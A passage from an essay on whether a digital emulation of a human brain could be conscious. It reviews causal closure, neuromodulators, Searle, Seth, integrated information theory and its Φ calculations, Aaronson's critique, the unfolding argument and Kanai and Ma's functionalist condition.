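A practical emulation therefore has to leave out nearly all the detail, so it needs scale separation, a level below which the details don't matter. The post gives three conditions for a suitable level of detail. It has to be simple enough to run, it has to contain everything that determines the person's experience, and it has to be "causally closed", meaning that the details at that level are enough to predict how they will change. If s is the brain's complete physical state, a(s) is the part that the model keeps and I is the sensory input, causal closure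 requires a rule F such that

a(s(t+1)) = F(a(s(t)), I(t)).

Suppose two brains have the same pattern of spikes now, but one contains more adenosine and is about to grow drowsy. A model that records only spikes starts both from the same state, so given the same input it must predict the same future for both and will be wrong about at least one. Adding adenosine to the model fixes this, but adenosine comes from ATP, whose movements depend on further details, and the model may need to include each of those too.

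The post argues that the brain probably has no level that meets all three conditions. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one program can run on many machines, but this separation uses more energy. Chips that blur it can be 10,000 times more efficient. A brain only ever has to run one mind, so there was no evolutionary advantage in using extra energy to keep the two separate. Evolution also tends to produce new mechanisms by modifying existing ones, which makes the levels hard to separate.

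That is a good reason to doubt that the brain has tidy layers like a computer's. But it could still have a level at which emulation works. A brain has to keep functioning while its temperature drifts and its molecules jostle, so evolution would have favored making the important signals insensitive to such changes. Chalmers expects this robustness for the same reason.

Readers of the post raised similar objections. One suggested that leaving out ATP might only remove a source of error, and that critics need to show that a neglected mechanism plays a major part in what the brain computes. The author replied that, with so many candidates, at least one probably plays such a part. If there were 20 candidates, each with an independent 10 percent chance of mattering, the chance that at least one mattered would be 88 percent. But on average only two would matter, and modellers could add those two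 unless doing so required adding many others.

Another reader pointed out that failing to copy a brain perfectly is very different from failing to produce a conscious emulation. The author agreed and said they were disputing the claim that an emulation would have the *same* experience. Fever, alcohol and lack of sleep all change brain chemistry a great deal, and people usually remain conscious, though they feel different. An emulation with somewhat wrong chemistry might also be conscious but feel different.

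### Chemistry outside the wiring

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, argues that a connectome is not enough to determine a person's psychological state, because it leaves out neuromodulators such as serotonin and dopamine, as well as hormones such as testosterone. In the worm, every neuron and synapse is subject to neuromodulation, which can silence a whole circuit or change its rhythm. In people, drugs can cause sleepiness, calm or excitement within minutes, probably without altering the connectome.

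According to Mandelbaum, this leaves two options. One is the biological theory, on which an emulation might not be conscious however detailed it was. The other is "subneural functionalism", on which consciousness still depends on function, but some of the relevant functions lie below the level of whole neurons. Subneural functionalism would preserve the third claim but not the second, because an emulation would need far more data, perhaps down to single molecules.

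The point about the connectome is correct, but the second option may require much less data than Mandelbaum fears. Neuromodulators often spread through the tissue around a synapse, so a model might not need their concentrations at every synapse. Storing the concentrations of 100 substances, at one byte each, for every ten-micrometre cube of a human brain would take 120 terabytes, less than a quarter of the storage needed for the wiring. The model would also need data on which receptors each neuron has, and measuring all this in one person's brain would be much harder than storing it.

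Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is a live option, not that it is true. One argument for it, from Block, uses an experiment in which people briefly see three rows of four letters. They can report only three or four of the twelve letters, but if a signal afterwards picks out one row, they can report three or four letters from that row, whichever it is. Block concludes that people consciously see more letters than they can report, so being conscious can't just mean being available for report. This would be a problem for theories that define consciousness by availability, but not for emulation in general, because the unreported letters presumably leave traces in the activity of visual neurons, and a faithful emulation would reproduce that activity too.

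Mandelbaum also argues that emulations without feelings might be useless. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an emulation that felt nothing might have no desires, and without desires it would not do anything. This can't be right for an emulation that behaves as the original did. If the person would have got up and gone to work, the emulation would too, whether or not the cause counts as a desire. An emulation that sat still instead would be an inaccurate copy, and tests of its behaviour would show that.

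### Storms and calculators

The remaining objections mainly concern the third claim. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) grants that a machine could think, since the brain is a machine, but denies that running a program could ever be enough for thought. He imagines following rules written in English that let him give good answers to questions in Chinese without understanding a word of it.

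Searle considers a program that copies a Chinese speaker's brain synapse by synapse, and imagines a man carrying it out by opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes. He says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argues that the program copies the pattern of firing but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding, just as a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anything wet.

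The usual reply is that some simulations are the real thing. If someone types 2 + 2 into a program that imitates the circuits of a pocket calculator, it really does add the numbers and gives 4. *From cacophony to hierarchy* adds that nobody can eat a simulated tikka masala, but digital money is real money. A simulation keeps the pattern but not the material, so it preserves whatever depends only on the pattern. The dispute is about whether consciousness depends only on the pattern. The storm comparison assumes that it doesn't and the calculator comparison assumes that it does, so neither settles the dispute.

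Searle would reject the comparison with a calculator. He holds that the symbols in a computer have meaning only for the people who program it and read its output. The program's "4" is the answer to a sum because somebody reads it that way, but a pain hurts even if nobody interprets it. A functionalist can reply that what matters in an emulation is how its states cause one another, which doesn't depend on a reader either.

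Chalmers designed the replacement argument to break this kind of deadlock, but it can also be applied to a storm. If computers replaced the raindrops one at a time, each computing what the missing drop would have done and passing the result to its neighbours, the storm would gradually stop being wet, and that wouldn't be strange. Gradual fading is strange in a brain only because the brain makes judgements about its own experience, and those judgements would become false. The argument therefore supports treating consciousness like calculation, rather than like a storm, only if we trust what Joe believes about himself.

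### Whether consciousness needs a living body

The neuroscientist Anil Seth, a co-author of *From cacophony to hierarchy*, gives a reason to think that consciousness is more like the storm. According to the paper's account of his work, a brain constantly predicts the state of its body, including heart rate, blood sugar and hormones, to keep it within safe limits. Feelings are what these predictions are like from the inside. On this view, consciousness is part of how a living thing keeps itself alive, so copying only the brain's computations may leave out what makes it conscious.

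The weaker form of this view holds that consciousness needs certain functions, and that living tissue matters only because it performs them. An emulation with a simulated body might then be conscious, since the model brain would regulate a simulated heart. But it would do nothing to keep its own computer running, so a robot that had to find its own power might be a better candidate. The stronger form, which Seth developed in 2025, holds that the living material itself matters, so simulating metabolism in any amount of detail would not make an emulation conscious.

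Machines can take over a patient's breathing, circulation or kidney function while the patient stays conscious, so consciousness evidently doesn't require the brain to control these processes at the time. But the patient's neurons are still metabolizing, so these cases don't show whether consciousness requires metabolism inside the cells.

Block uses evidence from evolution to suggest that consciousness may require the brain's electrochemical mechanism itself, in addition to the computations it performs. Comb jellies, which may be the oldest surviving branch of the animal family tree, have an almost entirely electrical nervous system at one stage of their lives. Most other animals use chemical signals between neurons, and they include all the strong candidates for consciousness. This evidence is weak, because comb jellies differ from people in many other ways, and a simple electrical nervous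 system may just perform simpler computations.

Wang Huaping, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that consciousness depends on dissipative (energy-using) processes in a particular physical system, so copying that system's structure cannot transfer consciousness to another. Computers also use energy, so the argument depends on what is special about how brains use it.

An ordinary experiment probably could not settle whether consciousness depends on neurons' signalling or on their metabolism. A neuron whose metabolism stops soon stops firing too, so either could explain a loss of consciousness. Only a part that reproduced a neuron's signalling but not its metabolism would separate the two explanations, and a person fitted with such parts would report that everything felt normal whichever explanation was correct.

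## What integrated information theory and its critics say about simulated brains

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the most detailed argument that an emulation on an ordinary computer would not be conscious. Giulio Tononi, a neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, published an early version in 2004. The theory doesn't require living tissue, so a silicon machine could be conscious. But whether it is conscious depends on how its physical parts affect one another, and hardly at all on the program it runs.

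### From experience to Φ

Most scientific theories of consciousness start from the brain, but proponents of integrated information theory (IIT) start from experience and ask what a physical system would have to be like to have it. In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five properties they think every experience has and match each with a physical requirement.

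| Property | In an experience | In a physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for whoever has it | The parts affect one another |
| Information | It is this experience and no other | The present state specifies a particular cause and effect |
| Integration | It is a single whole | Cutting the system in two loses something |
| Exclusion | It has definite limits | One definite set of parts counts, at one scale |
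| Composition | It has a structure, such as a left and a right side | Groups of parts have their own causes and effects, which overlap |

The physical requirements don't follow logically from the properties. Someone could agree that an experience is a single whole but think its unity comes from what the brain does with information, which a program could copy. Tononi's group presents the requirements as a good explanation of the properties, and thinks experiments on people should decide whether the theory is right.

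The calculation has four steps:

1. Describe the system as units that are each on or off. Put them into every possible combination of states and record what happens next.
2. Take a group of units and cut it in two by replacing the signals that cross the cut with random noise. Find the cut that does the least damage. The information lost there is the group's φₛ ("small phi").
3. Repeat this for every other group. If groups overlap, only the one with the highest φₛ counts, and Tononi calls it a complex.
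4. Work out which causes and effects each subset of the complex specifies (its "distinctions") and how these overlap (their "relations"). Each distinction and relation has its own φ, and the total is

Φ = Σ φ(distinctions) + Σ φ(relations).

According to integrated information theory, φₛ determines which units form a conscious system, Φ measures how conscious that system is, and the pattern of distinctions and relations determines what its experience is like.

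### Two units and a cut

Suppose two units, A and B, each take on the state the other had one step earlier. If A is on and B is off, A will certainly be off next and B on. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B is equally likely to be on or off next, which is a loss of one bit of information. Replacing the signal from B to A also loses one bit.

Now suppose B copies A, but A takes its state from something outside the pair. No signal goes from B to A, so a cut in that direction loses nothing.

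| Signals replaced by noise | A and B copy each other | Only B copies A |
|---|---|---|
| From A to B | 1 bit lost | 1 bit lost |
| From B to A | 1 bit lost | Nothing lost |
| φₛ (the smaller loss) | 1 bit | 0 |

The full calculation also considers what the present state reveals about the previous one, but a one-way chain still scores zero. So does any feed-forward network, in which signals never return to where they started. According to IIT, a system without feedback therefore can't be conscious.

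The theory also implies that the pair of units that copy each other has a minimal kind of experience. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) replies that any complete theory will imply that some very simple system is conscious, and that adding a minimum size just to avoid this would be unscientific. That is fair, though a theory could have a good reason to require something more complicated than two units.

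Calculating Φ quickly becomes impossible as systems get larger. A group of n units has 2ⁿ − 2 one-way cuts. That is 6 for three units and about 2×10⁹⁰ for the worm's 300 neurons, and every smaller group has its own cuts. Researchers usually work with networks of three to six units, and nobody has calculated Φ for a brain.

### A computer that simulates four units

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied the theory to a small network and a computer that simulates it exactly. The network has four units, P, Q, R and S. The computer has 117, including registers that hold the simulated states of those four, a stored program that describes how the network changes, a selector that uses the program to find the next state, and a clock. The computer takes eight updates to simulate one step of the network, and the simulation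 follows the same sequence of states as the network indefinitely.

| | Network | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Updates per step of the network | 1 | 8 |
| φₛ of the whole system | Above zero | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |

A computer's clock shows how such a large machine can score zero. The clock drives the other parts but normally doesn't depend on signals from them, so a cut in the direction from those parts to the clock loses nothing, as in the one-way chain. Even without the clock, the computer doesn't form a large complex. Its signals pass through a few bottlenecks, so it breaks up into small pieces, such as parts of the memory.

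The researchers then simulated a different four-unit network. Its causes and effects differed greatly from those of the first network, but the computer's own causes and effects stayed simple and much the same. The computer's Φ therefore depended on its hardware and hardly at all on what it was simulating.

People who develop IIT made these calculations, which show what the theory implies but don't test whether it is true. The calculations also assume that the computer's units are its individual logic gates. Someone might object that the units should be larger parts, such as whole registers. Marshall and colleagues answer that the computer still fails to match the network at larger scales, partly because IIT counts a collection of gates as a unit only if the collection is itself integrated.

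The calculation covers only 117 units, and extending its conclusion to real computers relies on argument. Marshall and colleagues point out that the same design could be extended to simulate any system, and they expect its structure to stay just as fragmented. That seems plausible for a machine of the same design, but modern processors are more complicated, and nobody has analysed one this way.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) also describes three networks of three units each that give the same outputs and go through equivalent sequences of internal states. Their units are connected differently, so their causal structures differ, and two of the networks have the same φₛ but different Φ. Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation requires the copy to follow the same update rule as the original, though its states may be labelled differently. According to IIT, even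 a copy that met this definition could have a different experience, or none.

### The same program on different hardware

Tononi and Koch (2015) conclude that a computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience next to nothing. Christof Koch is a neuroscientist and one of the theory's best-known supporters. An earlier version of their paper, *Consciousness* (2014), compares the simulation to one of a giant star, which doesn't bend space around the computer. Searle makes the same point with a simulated storm, but IIT adds a reason to think consciousness is like gravity and unlike arithmetic, because it identifies consciousness with a physical property that the simulation represents but doesn't reproduce.

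The computer itself is as physical as the brain, so Tononi and Koch apply the theory to its transistors. They suspect that the computer would break up into many tiny complexes, because each part of a digital circuit receives signals from only a few others, whereas a neuron in a human brain has roughly a thousand or more synapses.

Neuromorphic hardware, which has physical parts that signal to one another somewhat as neurons do, might be different. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) accepts that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as people. Marshall and colleagues want to calculate whether neuromorphic designs have a high Φ, but say this will be harder because these designs lack the bottlenecks that made the ordinary computer easy to analyse. Building one chip per neuron and connecting the chips like a brain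 might not be enough. If each chip were a small conventional computer, it might break up into fragments and not count as a single unit.

On this theory, the same scan of a person's brain could produce a conscious emulation on one machine and an unconscious one on another. Both would remember the person's childhood and claim to be conscious.

### Grids with more Φ than a brain

In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described a system that multiplies a list of numbers by a fixed table of other numbers. Every output depends on every input, so cutting the system into any two large parts loses a lot of information. With a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, its Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. Yet the operation is simple and closely related to the error correction in a DVD player.

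Aaronson used an older definition of Φ, which adds the losses in both directions and so gives even the one-way chain a score above zero. Aaronson reports in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi, rather than appealing to the change of definition, accepted that a large network of this kind would be conscious. Tononi added that even a flat, square grid of XOR gates, each of which is on if exactly one of its two inputs is on, would be conscious. Aaronson estimates that a square grid of n gates has a Φ of about √n, so a trillion gates would give about a million, and there is no upper limit. Gates in a single line would have a tiny Φ however many there were.

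Tononi's main defence is that science often overturns common sense, and that a theory should be judged on how well it explains the facts. The cerebellum has about 69 billion neurons, more than four times as many as the cortex, but losing it hardly affects consciousness. IIT explains this by the lack of connections between the cerebellum's modules.

Aaronson objects that Tononi is relying on common sense here too. Nobody has shown that the cerebellum lacks a consciousness of its own. If researchers can treat its lack of consciousness as a fact that supports the theory, they can treat the grid's as a fact that counts against it. He compares a theory that gets clear cases wrong to a thermometer that shows boiling water as colder than ice.

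Tononi also argues that staring at a blank wall is a rich experience, full of locations with distances between them, and that a grid-like structure in the brain must account for it. Aaronson replies that staring at a rope also gives an experience of ordered points, yet under the theory a line of gates is not conscious. Even if a grid in the visual cortex explains how space looks to a person, the grid may need the rest of the brain to produce that experience.

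The philosopher Pruss (2024) gives a simpler example, in which two hard drives endlessly swap their contents. It works like the pair of units that copy each other, but each unit has more states. By the simplified calculation, a cut between two one-terabyte drives would lose eight trillion bits. Pruss admits that defenders of IIT could change how the measure treats units with more than two states. That change wouldn't help with Aaronson's examples, because they also work with units that are only on or off.

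Aaronson argues persuasively that a high Φ isn't enough for consciousness, but he allows that it might be necessary. If it is, an emulation on an ordinary computer would still be unconscious, so rejecting the theory's verdict on emulations requires an argument that doesn't rely on his grids.

### What experiments can show

IIT has led to a medical test for consciousness. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain and use an EEG to measure how complex the response is. According to Marshall and colleagues, this measure, called the "perturbational complexity index", reliably distinguishes conscious from unconscious people, including patients under anaesthesia or with brain injuries. Its success suggests that a conscious brain needs parts that interact widely without all doing the same thing.

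However, the index and Φ are different measures. If researchers applied a simulated pulse to a faithful emulation, the simulated EEG would be as complex as the original person's, so the index would be high even though the hardware's φₛ might be zero. The test's success in patients therefore gives no reason to prefer IIT's conclusion about emulations to a functionalist's.

Doerig and colleagues made a more general objection in 2019, called the unfolding argument:

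1. Take a network with feedback, and decide how many steps it has to run for.
2. Build a separate copy of each unit for every step, and let the copies for one step feed only the copies for the next.
3. The new network gives the same outputs as the original for any inputs over that period.
4. Its signals only go forwards, so its φₛ is zero.
5. Experiments on consciousness rely on what people say and do, so no such experiment could tell the two networks apart.

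Unfolding one hour of a human brain's activity, at a thousand steps per second, would take about 3×10¹⁷ model neurons. Nobody will build such a network, but the argument by Doerig and colleagues only requires that it be possible in principle. They conclude that theories like IIT are either false or beyond the reach of science. Albantakis notes that later authors generalised the argument to other theories that require a particular physical mechanism.

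Albantakis replies that researchers can trust what healthy adults report because people know from their own case that they have experiences. The unfolded network's reports would lack that support, so they wouldn't count as evidence even though the words would be the same. This is a reasonable defence of experiments on people, who all have brains with feedback, but it doesn't help with emulations. Applying the theory to a computer requires assuming that a relationship found in brains also holds for a machine that behaves the same but is wired differently, and behaviour can't confirm that.

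Experiments can still test what the theory predicts about brains. In 2025, the Cogitate Consortium published a study in *Nature* that tested IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. According to the workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a widespread network, including the prefrontal cortex, broadcasts it to the rest of the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions in advance. The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at images for different lengths of time.

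The results cast doubt on a central prediction of both IIT and workspace theory. IIT predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay active and in synchrony for as long as an image was visible. Some of these areas did stay active, but the lasting synchrony didn't appear. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the image disappeared. This burst was mostly absent, and the prefrontal cortex carried less information about the images than expected.

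The choice between them matters for emulation because, as Koch writes in Scientific American, the two theories come to opposite conclusions about consciousness in engineered systems. If being conscious just means broadcasting information in the right way, a faithful emulation would be conscious too. But the contest tested where and when activity occurs in human brains, and nobody calculated Φ for any of the participants. Even a clear win for IIT would therefore not have shown whether the theory is right about computers.

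One of IIT's more unusual predictions might provide better evidence. According to the theory, a silent neuron contributes to experience as long as it *could* fire, so disabling neurons that weren't going to fire should change what a person experiences. Albantakis says researchers are now testing this prediction. A positive result would be hard to explain if consciousness depended only on the brain's activity. A functionalist could accept it, though, because disabling a neuron also changes how the brain would respond to other inputs.

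### Twin Tononi

In a version of Chalmers's replacement argument, Shanahan imagines that digital simulations replace Tononi's neurons without his knowledge. Shanahan calls the result Twin Tononi, a digital copy that insists it is conscious and defends IIT. The twin then sees a scan of its own head and learns about the replacement.

The twin can refuse to believe the scan, stop claiming to be conscious, or give up IIT. Shanahan thinks it would give up IIT, because Tononi and Koch say their own consciousness is the one thing they are certain of, and the twin is just as certain of its own. Tononi and Koch would have to tell the twin that it is wrong about being conscious.

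Shanahan next imagines somebody torturing the twin and then switching Tononi's biological neurons back on, with the memory of the torture intact. According to IIT, nobody felt any pain. Shanahan doubts that the restored Tononi would accept this. He then imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, with the memory erased before the switch back, and suggests that nobody would agree, however committed to the theory. Even if he is right, this is weak evidence against IIT, because someone who was 95 percent sure of the theory could sensibly turn down $10,000 to avoid a five percent chance of being tortured.

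Shanahan's point about self-knowledge is stronger. People don't find out that they are conscious by measuring their Φ, and the low-Φ twin says the same things as Tononi for parallel reasons, so it is hard to see how a high Φ could justify Tononi's certainty that he is conscious. In *Only what exists can cause*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022) hold that a person's conscious experience, not their neurons, truly causes what they do. But if a computer with no such experience produces the same words, the experience isn't needed to explain them. Shanahan admits that functionalism has a similar problem, because people have no direct access to their brain's functional organisation either.

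The thought experiment also depends on what replaces the neurons. Shanahan assumes that Φ falls as digital parts replace them. If each part were a suitable device that took the neuron's place and kept its connections, the result would be neuromorphic hardware, and the theory might count the twin as conscious. The conflict is clearest if the replacement parts send all their signals to one conventional computer that does the processing for the whole brain.

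### The functionalist answer

Kanai and Ma agree with IIT that consciousness must depend on what a system is like in itself, whatever an observer says about it. Their disagreement is about which features matter. In their June 2026 paper, they separate three relations between a machine and what it computes:

- A machine *simulates* a brain if an observer can interpret its states as representing the brain's. This is looser than Sandberg and Bostrom's definition.
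- It *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, across all the relevant inputs and disturbances and not only during one run.
- It *intrinsically realizes* the computation if those states are also real divisions within the machine, which affect how it behaves, instead of groupings that an observer has chosen.

The last condition is there to exclude cases like Putnam's rock, where the observer's labels do the work of dividing up the states.

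Kanai and Ma earlier defined a system's functional states by its outputs for every possible series of inputs. They now think this definition is too weak, and explain why with a network much like the pair of units that copy each other. Unit A copies unit B, and B copies A, except that an input pulse makes B take the opposite state to A. The network's output is A's state. An unfolded version of the network and a lookup table could both give the same outputs.

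The difference appears when someone interferes. Holding B off in the original network turns A off at the next step and keeps it off, whatever the input. The unfolded version has a separate B for each step, so holding one of them off leaves the later ones free, and another pulse can turn the output back on. The table doesn't need a part for B, because it only has to list outputs. So, as IIT's supporters would agree, matching a system's inputs and outputs isn't enough if consciousness depends on what happens inside it.

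The stronger condition compares how the brain and the machine respond to interference. Let F_B(s, a) be the brain's next state when it is in state s and somebody does a to it, where a can be a normal input or a disturbance to some internal part. Let F_M be the same for the machine. There must be a one-to-one matching h between their states, and another, k, between the things one can do to them, so that

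h(F_B(s, a)) = F_M(h(s), k(a)).

This means that disturbing the brain and then finding the matching machine state gives the same result as making the matching disturbance to the machine. Anything measurable inside the brain must also have a counterpart in the machine, and the states of both must be real divisions. If the body or surroundings are part of what makes the brain conscious, the machine needs counterparts for those too.

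Kanai and Ma then prove that if consciousness depends only on this structure, any machine that meets the condition has the same conscious properties as the brain. They admit that the proof follows almost immediately from the definitions. It is useful because it shows that a critic has to name something that consciousness needs and the emulation lacks. Tononi names physical integration, and biological theorists name living tissue.

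No real emulation would match a brain exactly, so the claim also has an approximate version. In this version, if the two structures differ by less than ε, the experiences differ by less than L × ε, where L is a constant that measures how sensitive experience is to changes in structure. This assumes that small changes in structure never cause large changes in experience. Nobody knows whether that is true or how to measure either difference.

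Kanai and Ma say that an ordinary computer "may or may not" meet their condition, but one of their examples suggests that it could. In that example, a machine stores A and B in two memory cells and updates them under the control of a clock, and they count this as realizing the two-unit network. An emulation that kept each neuron's state in its own part of memory would work in much the same way.

Findlay's computer also has a register for each of the four simulated units, so it seems to pass this test too, at least if one ignores the eight updates between steps. The same 117 gates could then have the network's structure by Kanai and Ma's standard but a φₛ of zero by IIT's.

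The shared processor is the main reason for doubt. A fault in it could disturb millions of simulated neurons at once, and no single part of a brain plays the same role. Whether this matters depends on the scale of comparison. The computer is nothing like a brain at the scale of logic gates, but it might match one closely at the scale of simulated neurons. IIT counts only the scale with the most integration. Kanai and Ma, who have no rule for choosing a scale, suggest that a genuine unit might be a combination of hardware elements, and that a system might be conscious at more than one scale at once. They concede that whether a simulation can be conscious depends on whether IIT is right to exclude every scale but one.

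They also leave open whether consciousness depends on computation, though their proof assumes it does. Their mathematics covers only systems that have a finite number of states and change in fixed steps without randomness, whereas real brains are noisy and change continuously. They don't yet have a method for finding the relevant structure in a real brain, so nobody could currently use their condition to check an emulation.
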